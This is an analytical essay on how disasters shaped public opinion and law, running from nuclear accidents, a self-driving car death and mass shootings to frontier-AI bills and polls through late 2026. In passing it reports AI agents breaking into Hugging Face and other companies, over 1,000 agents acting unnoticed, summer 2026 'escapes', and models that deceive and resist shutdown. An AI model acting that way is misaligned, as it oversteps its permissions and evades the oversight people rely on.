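On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. According to Retro Report's *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears, but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them*, 140,000 people fled and nobody died. Nobody discovered that half the fuel had melted until five years later, so the public was reacting to an accident that seemed milder than it was.

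The Harris poll had been asking Americans for years whether they favored "the building of more nuclear power plants in the United States". Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. By August, the lead had grown back to 19 points. A presidential commission reported on the accident in late October, and opponents led in two polls that autumn. By January 1980 supporters were 12 points ahead, so they had regained a little under half of their lost lead in nine months. The accident's apparent effect therefore depended on when the poll was taken, since most of the drop seen in April was gone by August but had partly returned by January.

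Public opinion had started to turn against nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, Harris found 56% against a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% in favor. CBS News and The New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident and got almost the same result. The share calling nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, to 30%. Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues (2018) review earlier research in *The Fukushima Accident and Public Perceptions about Nuclear Power around the Globe* and conclude that Three Mile Island reinforced a decline that had begun in the mid-1970s and led to an anti-nuclear majority in the 1980s.

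*Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a pollster that specializes in nuclear energy, dates the drop in support for new plants to 1982. By then the 1979 energy crisis had passed and people saw no need for more. The Harris figures show that the accident had an immediate effect, but the end of the energy crisis may have done more to make opposition last.

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the public successfully demanded more regulation after the accident. It suggests that people might react similarly to an AI system that did serious but not catastrophic damage. The 1979 polls are consistent with a demand for stricter safety rules, but they show little support for abolition. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary moratorium on new plants until the safety questions were answered, while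 only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. Only 21% to 26% objected to licensing more plants if the government insisted on better safety standards. Americans had a similar preference in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll on AI, where safety standards were far more popular than a stop.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out its backup power, and the operators lost control of the reactors. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

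WIN-Gallup, an international network of polling firms, then surveyed 47 countries. According to *Japan Earthquake Jolts Global Views on Nuclear Energy* (2011), a release from the network's Irish member, RED C, the worldwide lead of nuclear energy's supporters over its opponents fell from 25 points to 6. Together Magazine reported that 57% were for nuclear energy and 32% against it before the accident, compared with 49% for and 43% against afterward. In Japan, supporters went from leading by 34 points to trailing by 7.

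However, the "before" figures came from people's recollections, not from an earlier poll. According to the archive record of Gallup International's *Global Snap Poll on Tsunami in Japan* (2011), pollsters conducted all the interviews between March 21 and April 10 and asked people what they had thought before the earthquake. Bauer and colleagues compared the survey with historical polls and concluded that people overestimate how much they have changed their minds.

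The size of that error is unclear. Among people who took a side, support fell by 11 points in WIN-Gallup's worldwide totals. Bauer and colleagues' database of polls shows a median fall of 16.5 points across 32 countries, while their statistical model estimates an average fall of 9 points across 23 countries. These estimates cover different sets of countries, so WIN-Gallup's worldwide figure could be about right even if its figures for particular countries are not.

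Support also fell in the United States. *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis* (Koch, 2011) reports that 47% of Americans supported increased use of nuclear power in October 2010 and 39% did in the week after the accident. These figures come from separate polls. If both had about 1,000 respondents, the 8-point drop is nearly twice the margin of error for the change.

Some of the lost support for nuclear power soon returned. An Ipsos poll in 24 countries found 62% opposed in April 2011, NS Energy reported. By September, opposition had fallen to 55%, according to DW's *Chain reaction* (2011). In Britain, support was back to its previous level later that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Poll*. PoliticsHome's *Where was the ‘Fukushima effect’?* reported that British academics who had surveyed opinion in 2005 and 2010 were surprised to find that opposition had fallen since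 the accident.

### Why Germany closed its reactors

Six months after Fukushima, Germany was the only country that had abandoned nuclear power in response, by DW's count. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Italy voted to remain without nuclear power, and Belgium and Switzerland considered plans to give it up, according to Uekoetter (2012).

An unusually large fall in support can't explain the German decision. Bauer and colleagues put Germany in a group with Denmark, France and the United States, where support for nuclear power among people who were either for or against it fell by about 22 points on average, but France and the United States kept most of their reactors. Japan, where WIN-Gallup found the sharpest fall, suspended nuclear generation but began restarting reactors in 2015. In April 2011, 45% of Japanese people still considered nuclear power a viable option and 71%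 supported modernizing it, according to Ipsos (2011).

Germany had been preparing to leave nuclear power for decades. Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power* reports that a majority of Germans had doubted its merits since the early 1980s, and credits a grassroots movement that included nuclear physicists. According to Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit*, the Green campaign against nuclear energy gained large-scale support after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The Greens entered the national government in 1998, and in 2000 the government agreed on a plan to close every plant by 2022. (The foundation is close to the Greens, but these dates are not in dispute.)

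In 2010 Angela Merkel's center-right coalition passed a law that let Germany's nuclear reactors run longer, then repealed it months later, after Fukushima. Germany was therefore returning to its earlier plan to phase out nuclear power, which is much easier for a government than making a new plan during a crisis.

Germans also had an alternative to nuclear power in mind. The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal* traces the word *Energiewende*, or energy transition, to a 1980 book that promised growth "Without Oil and Uranium". By the early 2010s, citizens owned more than half of the country's renewable generating capacity through cooperatives, farms and rooftop panels. People elsewhere also believed in an alternative. In GlobeScan's *Opposition to Nuclear Energy Grows* (2011), 71% of people across 23 countries thought their country could almost entirely replace coal and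 nuclear energy within 20 years. Germany differed in having both a timetable for closing its nuclear plants and many voters who already earned money from renewable power.

Researchers disagree about how much the public influenced nuclear policy. Jewell (2017) disputes the popular view that Germany and Japan took different paths because of anti-nuclear feeling and a capable democratic government. Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, studied 12 democracies and suggest, as a hypothesis for later research, that policy change was more likely where challengers of existing policy mobilized intensely. Both views are compatible with the German case, since protest may have mattered mainly because it had put the Greens in government and a closure plan into law long before 2011.

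### How American opinion on nuclear power recovered

Fukushima had little lasting effect on support for nuclear energy in the United States. A record 62% favored it in 2010, and supporters still outnumbered opponents through 2015, according to Gallup. A majority opposed it only in 2016, five years after the accident, when gas was relatively cheap. Support was back to 61% in 2025 (Gallup, *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*). By March 2026, 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 37% in 2013, although 53% still opposed a plant in their own area (Gallup, 2026).

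Bisconti Research (2026) found even higher support, with 77% in favor but only 30% strongly in favor. Much of this support is therefore mild and might weaken again after an accident.

The end of the energy crisis in the early 1980s and cheap gas in 2016 both seem to have reduced support for nuclear power by making it less necessary. If AI follows the same pattern, support for restricting it may depend as much on how useful people find it in a given year as on how recently it did harm. But people use AI for many different purposes, so they can't judge its usefulness as simply as that of nuclear power, which produces the same electricity as gas.

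### A death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. This is the closest comparison to recent AI incidents because the car was an AI system.

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that 63% of US drivers surveyed by the American Automobile Association (AAA) in December 2017 would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. That share rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death, and was 71% a year after the crash, according to AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the 10-point rise is well outside it and the 2-point fall is within it. Fear had therefore barely declined in a year, a much slower recovery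 than after Three Mile Island.

| Event and measure | Before | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island: supporters' lead on building more US plants (Resources for the Future) | 26 points | 1 point | 19 points in August 1979, 12 points in January 1980 |
| Fukushima: support for nuclear power in 24 countries (NS Energy) | no comparable poll | 38% | 45% within six months |
| Tempe: afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA) | 63% | 73% | 71% after a year |

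The baseline matters here too. In early 2017, before the crash, 78% of drivers were afraid, more than in either later poll. The crash may have reversed a real improvement in trust, or the December figure may have been unusually low. Herzberg's death was also one of several widely reported incidents with automated vehicles that spring, so AAA's polls can't isolate its effect.

Despite a 10-point rise in fear, regulators responded with targeted rules and did not impose a general ban. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests in the state but let other companies continue theirs. One of them, Waymo, began charging passengers for rides in the Phoenix suburbs that December. In 2021 the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

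AAA asked people about riding in self-driving cars, so their answers are a limited guide to support for laws. Anyone can decline a ride, but that wouldn't have protected Herzberg, who was on foot. Someone might refuse to ride in a self-driving car and still see no reason to ban them, or might enjoy the ride and want stricter rules to protect pedestrians. Self-driving cars were also easier to restrict than a frontier model. Ducey could keep one company's cars off Arizona's roads, but a governor has much less control over an AI agent that runs in another state and reaches computers everywhere.

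### Mass shootings

Mass shootings are frequent enough for researchers to compare many of them, but they still disagree about how shootings affect public opinion. *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (Newman and Hartman, 2019) matched a 2010 survey of more than 50,000 Americans with the locations of earlier shootings. With other characteristics held constant, the predicted probability of wanting stricter gun laws was 39.4% for people living in a zip code where a mass shooting had happened and 32.2% for those living farthest from one. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. It was stronger for shootings with more victims, and was still detectable for shootings more than ten years earlier but not more than twenty.

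National reactions have been much shorter. Newman and Hartman note that nationwide support for gun control jumped around the time of the school shootings at Columbine in 1999 and Newtown in 2012, then quickly resumed its long decline. An event may therefore have a lasting effect on people who live nearby and only a brief one on those who see it on the news. Some AI incidents, such as a deepfake scandal at a school, affect a local community, but most, such as an agent breaking into a company's servers, do not.

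David Barney and Brian Schaffner reanalyzed the part of the data that followed the same people over time. They found that a nearby shooting had almost no average effect on support for gun control, because Democrats became more supportive and Republicans became less supportive. Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019) summarizes this result as polarization with no net movement.

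The dispute is about whom to count as newly exposed. In their reply, *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data* (2019), Newman and Hartman point out that 64% of the 2,592 people whom Barney and Schaffner counted as exposed had already lived within 100 miles of another mass shooting in roughly the previous five years. If an earlier shooting had already changed their minds, another might have little further effect. After excluding people with such recent exposure, Newman and Hartman estimated that a nearby shooting raised the odds of supporting stricter gun control by 27% in one model and 41% in another. In an evenly split group, a 27% rise in the odds would raise support from 50% to 56%.

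This result is fragile. When Newman and Hartman excluded everyone exposed in the previous ten years, the 27% effect fell to 5%, which could easily be chance. If earlier shootings had been hiding the effect, excluding more of the people exposed to them should have made it clearer. The reply also focuses mainly on the average effect, so it doesn't settle whether the parties moved apart.

Polls about AI have the same problem of earlier exposure, because many people had already heard about the Hugging Face break-in when the Medicare breach became public.

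### More bills, and who decides their direction

Mass shootings have a clearer effect on legislatures than on public opinion. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin 2019, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020) covers 20,409 state firearm bills and the 3,199 resulting laws from 1990 to 2014. It compares states that had just had a mass shooting with all the others. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of gun deaths, but a shooting led to 15% more firearm bills in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in the average state. The increase was larger after shootings that were deadlier or received more media coverage.

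Which laws passed then depended on the party in power. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Shootings had no significant effect on laws passed by Democratic legislatures, or on the number of laws tightening restrictions. People can use the same shooting to argue for opposite laws, because gun-rights advocates see it as a reason to let more people carry guns for protection.

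The finding on tighter laws is weaker than it looks. Pairs of readers classified each law from a short summary, and they disagreed so often that only 37% of the laws entered this part of the analysis. The method also misses any response that occurred in every state at once. The data end in 2014, before some of the recent growth in organized campaigning for gun control. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that advocates of stricter laws would now be better informed and more prepared to promote specific policies whenever guns made the news. But more than 400 cities and towns had adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

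Voters may punish a party without getting a new law. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) found that a mass shooting made gun policy more salient and reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened.

Unlike with guns, the American parties had not taken firmly opposing positions on AI before the incidents began, and their voters still held similar views on strict regulation in the summer of 2026. An AI incident is therefore less likely than a mass shooting to push the parties' voters in opposite directions, at least until their leaders give them a reason to disagree. Voters were much more divided by party on the pace and risks of AI that September, which suggests this could change.

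### When a shock led to a ban

Mass shootings did lead to broad bans in Britain and Australia. Newman and Hartman recount that after a gunman killed 16 children and a teacher in Dunblane, Scotland, in 1996, the British parliament passed two firearms acts and banned private handgun ownership. The same year, after a massacre of 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, the Australian government introduced an agreement that outlawed automatic and semi-automatic weapons and pump-action shotguns. Like the German nuclear exit, these bans removed a whole class of product.

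In Germany, an organized movement already existed, the government was ready to act, and substitutes were available. A handful of cases can't prove that a ban requires all three, but they give some idea of how much each matters.

A movement helps, but it isn't enough. The United States had an active anti-nuclear movement in 1979, yet three months after the Three Mile Island accident, the share of Americans who sympathized with the movement was only 4 points higher than a year before. A movement also doesn't have to exist before the event. The Snowdrop petition, Britain's best-known campaign against handguns, began after Dunblane. Opponents of the AI race were already marching in San Francisco before OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, so on this point AI resembles German nuclear power more than British handguns.

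The government's position seems to matter more. In Germany, a coalition that had just extended the reactors' lives reversed its decision, and the national governments of Britain and Australia chose to tighten gun laws after mass shootings. American state legislatures had many more shootings to respond to, and Republican ones responded by loosening gun laws. A shock creates an opportunity for whoever is in office, and a government that opposes a restriction can wait for attention to fade, as Downs expected it to.

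People who support a ban lose less if they don't use the banned product or can easily replace it. Few Britons owned a handgun, and German households could get their electricity from another source without noticing. But closing ChatGPT would take away a tool that more than a billion people use every week. A ban on building more powerful models would be easier to accept because people could keep using the existing ones, though they would give up any benefits the new models might have brought to medicine and science.

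Enforcement is harder for AI than for any of these products. Inspectors can see whether a reactor is running, and Germany could close its reactors without asking France to do the same. Software is easy to copy, and a country that banned superintelligence would still be exposed to a superintelligence built in another country.

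## What lawmakers did about frontier models

Between 2024 and 2026, American lawmakers proposed rules for frontier models that ranged from requiring a published safety plan to permanently banning superintelligence. California and New York enacted narrower rules in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The escapes of 2026 gave supporters of wider restrictions much better examples, but by early December Congress had not passed any of those restrictions.

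### California and New York settle for disclosure

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill counts as a slowdown measure because it would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

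Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model used in a risky setting could be more dangerous. He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. Earlier that month he had signed several laws on election and sexual deepfakes.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and refrain from punishing employees who report dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million.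 SB 53 does not stop a company from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, provided it describes those tests honestly.

No harm incident explains why SB 53 succeeded after SB 1047 failed. Supporters of SB 1047 had mostly cited expert warnings about future weapons and cyberattacks. Supporters of SB 53 relied on a report Newsom had commissioned after the veto, which found growing evidence that models could help people make weapons or escape control. SB 53 also dropped the earlier bill's ban on risky releases, and the AI company Anthropic endorsed it. The Raines had sued OpenAI a month before Newsom signed SB 53, but a single death is far below the law's threshold for catastrophe. Lawmakers dealt with chatbots and suicide separately, in SB 243 and AB 1064.

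New York's RAISE Act also lost its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but at a later stage. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025 with the ban and with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on SB 53. The final version drops the ban and lowers the maximum first fine to $1 million. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office to oversee developers. The sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had also based their case mainly on what models might soon be able to do.

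### The 99–1 vote and the fight over preemption

Both laws exist partly because the US Senate rejected a federal freeze on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate version tied the freeze to federal broadband money. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against removal.

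Worries about children and deepfakes were central to that result. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect a state law against cloning singers' voices. She and Ted Cruz, the freeze's main sponsor in the Senate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child-safety groups warned that companies would use those words to defeat the exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and proposed the amendment that removed the freeze.

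The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the freeze. Once Blackburn withdrew, it was likely to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Many Republican governors also objected to losing power to Washington, whatever they thought of AI. Still, the proposal had been close to passing, and the argument that defeated it was about harms people had already seen. Because the freeze covered nearly all AI laws, its defeat also left California free to enact SB 53 three months later.

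In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to pass similar preemption language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), but Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds. The order also called for a federal bill to override state laws, except those on child safety.

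In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House AI bill that would preempt state laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can start lawsuits and withhold money, but only Congress or a court can override state laws in general.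 Congress had not done so as of early December 2026.

The public seems less hostile to preemption than the Senate vote suggests. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) found that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. In a YouGov poll that spring, more people opposed preemption than supported it. These results are compatible because a person can want Washington to lead without wanting it to cancel state laws before it has written its own. A strong federal law that preempted state laws might therefore be popular, unlike a freeze on state laws with no federal law to replace them.

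### A ban and a pledge in the same month

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was the first major frontier proposal whose sponsors based their case on loss-of-control incidents. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, they cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, also cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked other companies, and notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what more than 1,000 of its agents had been doing.

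The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

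How much the bill would ban depends on its definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The strongest models of late 2026 already write software and prove theorems at that level, so a court might decide that the ban covers products people use now. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans, which researchers have repeatedly found in existing models. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that AI could bring medical breakthroughs. But voters who support banning a future system may not support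 a ban that removes a current assistant.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Even the people most worried about advanced AI disagreed about it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

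On September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The one-page text asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", such as checks by outsiders and by an independent board committee (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

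The White House published the accord's first dates on December 3. By December 31, each company is to have a team that monitors model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

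| Measure | Main requirements | Power to stop a release | What supporters cited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safety protocol, yearly audit, ability to shut down | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | Warnings of future catastrophes | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | No | Expert report on growing capabilities | Signed, September 2025 |
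| RAISE Act, final version | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No | Warnings of future catastrophes | Signed, December 2025 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence, pause and approval for other advanced AI | Yes | Hugging Face and other escapes | Not passed by December 2026 |
| White House Accord | Safety team, outside auditor, board review | Only by the company's own choice | Recent safety failures | Voluntary, September 2026 |

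In response to the AI agents that escaped that summer, two members of Congress proposed prison sentences, while the president accepted a pledge. As with gun laws after mass shootings, the breadth of the response depended on who was responding. California's response fell between those two. On September 18, Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. Like Germany after Fukushima, California could move quickly because it already had a plan.

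### How many people want superintelligence banned

The poll that campaigners cite most often is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute released it that October alongside a public call it had organized to prohibit superintelligence. The poll's main finding was that 64% of 2,000 adults opposed building superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

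That figure combines two different opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said superintelligence should never be developed, and 34% would allow it, but not before there is proof that it would be safe and stay under human control. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The Sanders and Casar ban is permanent, so the 30% is the closer measure of support for it. The 34% want something more like a slowdown, though it would be very strict if nobody could ever prove such a system safe.

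Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's own report, shows that respondents first read a definition describing systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that critics warned of extreme risks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that many researchers thought expert-level AI could turn into superhuman AI within months or even weeks. That last statement may have alarmed some respondents who had never considered the possibility.

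Opposition was higher among people who knew more about what AI can do. Of those with high scores on a knowledge test, 72% chose "never" or "only when safe", compared with 49% of those with low scores. This is evidence against attributing the opposition to ignorance. However, the test included items on whether AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who had followed warnings about AI would tend to score well.

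Support for a ban depends heavily on what other answers a survey offers. In 2023, before nearly all the incidents of this period, the Sentience Institute, a research group, found 63% in favor of banning AI smarter than humans. Its respondents judged the ban by itself, while Bryson Gillette's could choose to wait for proof of safety, so the later 30% doesn't mean that support halved. When the AI Policy Institute offered mandatory safety standards as the alternative in 2026, 21% chose a ban. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the October 2025 question since the escapes, so it isn't known whether the 30% has grown.

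Support for testing and disclosure is much higher, and was already high before the escapes became public. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey from June 18 and 19, a month before OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face.

| Proposal | Poll | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies disclose safety tests of their most powerful systems | Verasight, June 2026 | 89% |
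| Require independent review before deployment | Verasight, June 2026 | 89% |
| Let the federal government block the release of a risky system | Verasight, June 2026 | 80% |
| Have a bipartisan government agency regulate AI | Harvard CAPS/Harris, reported October 2026 | 74% |
| Pause advanced AI immediately until it is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 64% |
| Never develop superhuman AI | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 30% |

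Verasight gave respondents no neutral option, so its figures are probably somewhat too high. The 74% support for an agency reported in *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (McClellan, 2026) comes from a poll of voters for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies. The University of Maryland also found 74% in favor of a new federal AI agency in the spring of 2024. The wording and samples differ, but two and a half years of incidents have not obviously changed support for an agency.

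Both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have restricted the release of dangerous models, but the laws the two states eventually enacted do not. If Verasight's 80% figure is even roughly right, most Americans already wanted a stronger law than either state enacted, so weak public support can't explain why the final laws were narrow.

### Whether visible harms help frontier laws

Some campaigners hope that parents angry about chatbots and women angry about deepfakes will join a coalition that also wins rules for frontier models. The Future of Life Institute, which usually focuses on superintelligence, seems to be acting on this hope. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI companion apps. Politicians have formed unusual alliances too. Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both oppose new data centers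 and attended a conference on AI legislation in September.

The Senate vote of July 2025 is the best evidence for the coalition. Senators who cared mainly about children and musicians helped save the states' power to regulate frontier models, even if they had never thought about superintelligence. They could do this only because the freeze would have applied to every kind of AI law at once.

A Utah bill tested whether the coalition could pass a law as well as block one. In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring frontier developers to publish plans for addressing catastrophic risks and protecting children. The White House opposed the bill, and it did not become law. This was only one bill in one state, but its failure suggests that including child protection may not be enough to pass frontier rules over determined opposition, since a Republican sponsor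 in a state worried about children online should have had a good chance.

Politicians can also come to favor regulation without a harm incident. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 500 elected county, city and town officials, conducted in the spring of 2022 and again in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, three times the margin of error. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. The main event between the surveys was the release of ChatGPT, which showed people what AI could do before many had seen it do damage. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but the 18-point rise is much larger than any the tracking polls show after a harm incident.

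### Whether narrow laws use up the demand

Visible harms could also weaken support for frontier laws. If legislators can satisfy worried voters by outlawing nude-image apps, they may feel no need to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. Sacks applied similar logic to preemption in December 2025, when he answered critics by promising that the White House would not target state laws on child safety. A preemption bill with that exemption offers worried parents what they want and leaves others to defend frontier rules.

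Frontier rules are at risk because the 99–1 coalition depended on people who might accept such an exemption, as Blackburn nearly did. The Obernolte and Trahan draft also had a Democratic cosponsor, so by the summer of 2026 preemption was no longer a purely Republican effort.

There is less evidence that the public is satisfied. The Take It Down Act, SB 53, SB 243 and the RAISE Act all became law between Quinnipiac's polls of April 2025 and March 2026. Under Wlezien's thermostat model, these laws should have reduced demand for regulation, but the share saying the government was doing too little rose by 5 points. In the Annenberg survey of February to March 2026, 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little. However, some respondents may not have heard of the laws, and Trump's order against state laws may have given the impression that regulation was being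 loosened.

States that passed narrow laws don't seem to have lost interest in frontier models. Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart. New York enacted the RAISE Act, and its legislature then passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors. The same legislators often sponsor or support both kinds of law. Whatever makes a state willing to regulate chatbots probably also makes it willing to regulate their developers.

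### Money, China and party control

Sanders blames "AI oligarchs" for the lack of federal action, and Common Sense Media made a similar complaint about lobbying after Newsom vetoed AB 1064. On this view, public opinion matters little when it conflicts with what companies and the president want. This fits well with the fact that a power to block risky models has 80% support but no federal law grants it.

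The industry and the president disagreed for a few weeks in September 2026, which helps us separate their influence. Cappelletti reports that Trump's resistance to more oversight put him at odds with Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The company leaders had called for regulation, but they got an accord in which they were asked to regulate themselves. Party control and the president's own views therefore seem to have mattered more than the industry's stated wishes, at least at the federal level. However, executives can ask for rules in public while their lobbyists oppose each bill, and the accord does suit companies that would rather not have a regulator.

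Voters seem to share some of that cynicism. In Verasight's June survey, 43% thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought mainly to protect the public. 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, and 16% wanted the company to have it. In an earlier Verasight poll, 43% of voters said companies should be primarily responsible for AI safety, and 28% said the government should be. That could indicate more support for self-regulation, but people may have meant that companies should answer for the harm they cause, which is a reason to regulate them.

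The main argument against a pause is that if only American companies stop, China will build the same systems later and with less concern for safety. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union, and the bill calls for a similar agreement on superintelligence. Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House committee on China, wants a smaller agreement on inspections and safety standards.

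The argument is much weaker against a law like SB 53, which barely slows anyone down. This may partly explain why disclosure rules passed while bans did not. Opponents of state laws still invoke China, saying that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies, but a single federal disclosure law would remove that problem.

### The November 2026 midterms

The elections of November 2026 did not show that voters would punish politicians who left AI alone. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January, but AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). Even after its rise in Navigator's polls, AI ranked far below inflation, jobs and health care. Neither party was clearly more trusted on AI, so people who cared about the issue had no obvious party to vote for.

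When candidates did talk about AI, they often talked about data centers. Cappelletti cites a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year before. That 12-point rise is larger than the change in responses to most questions about AI in general. A candidate who won by opposing a data center has no mandate from voters on superintelligence.

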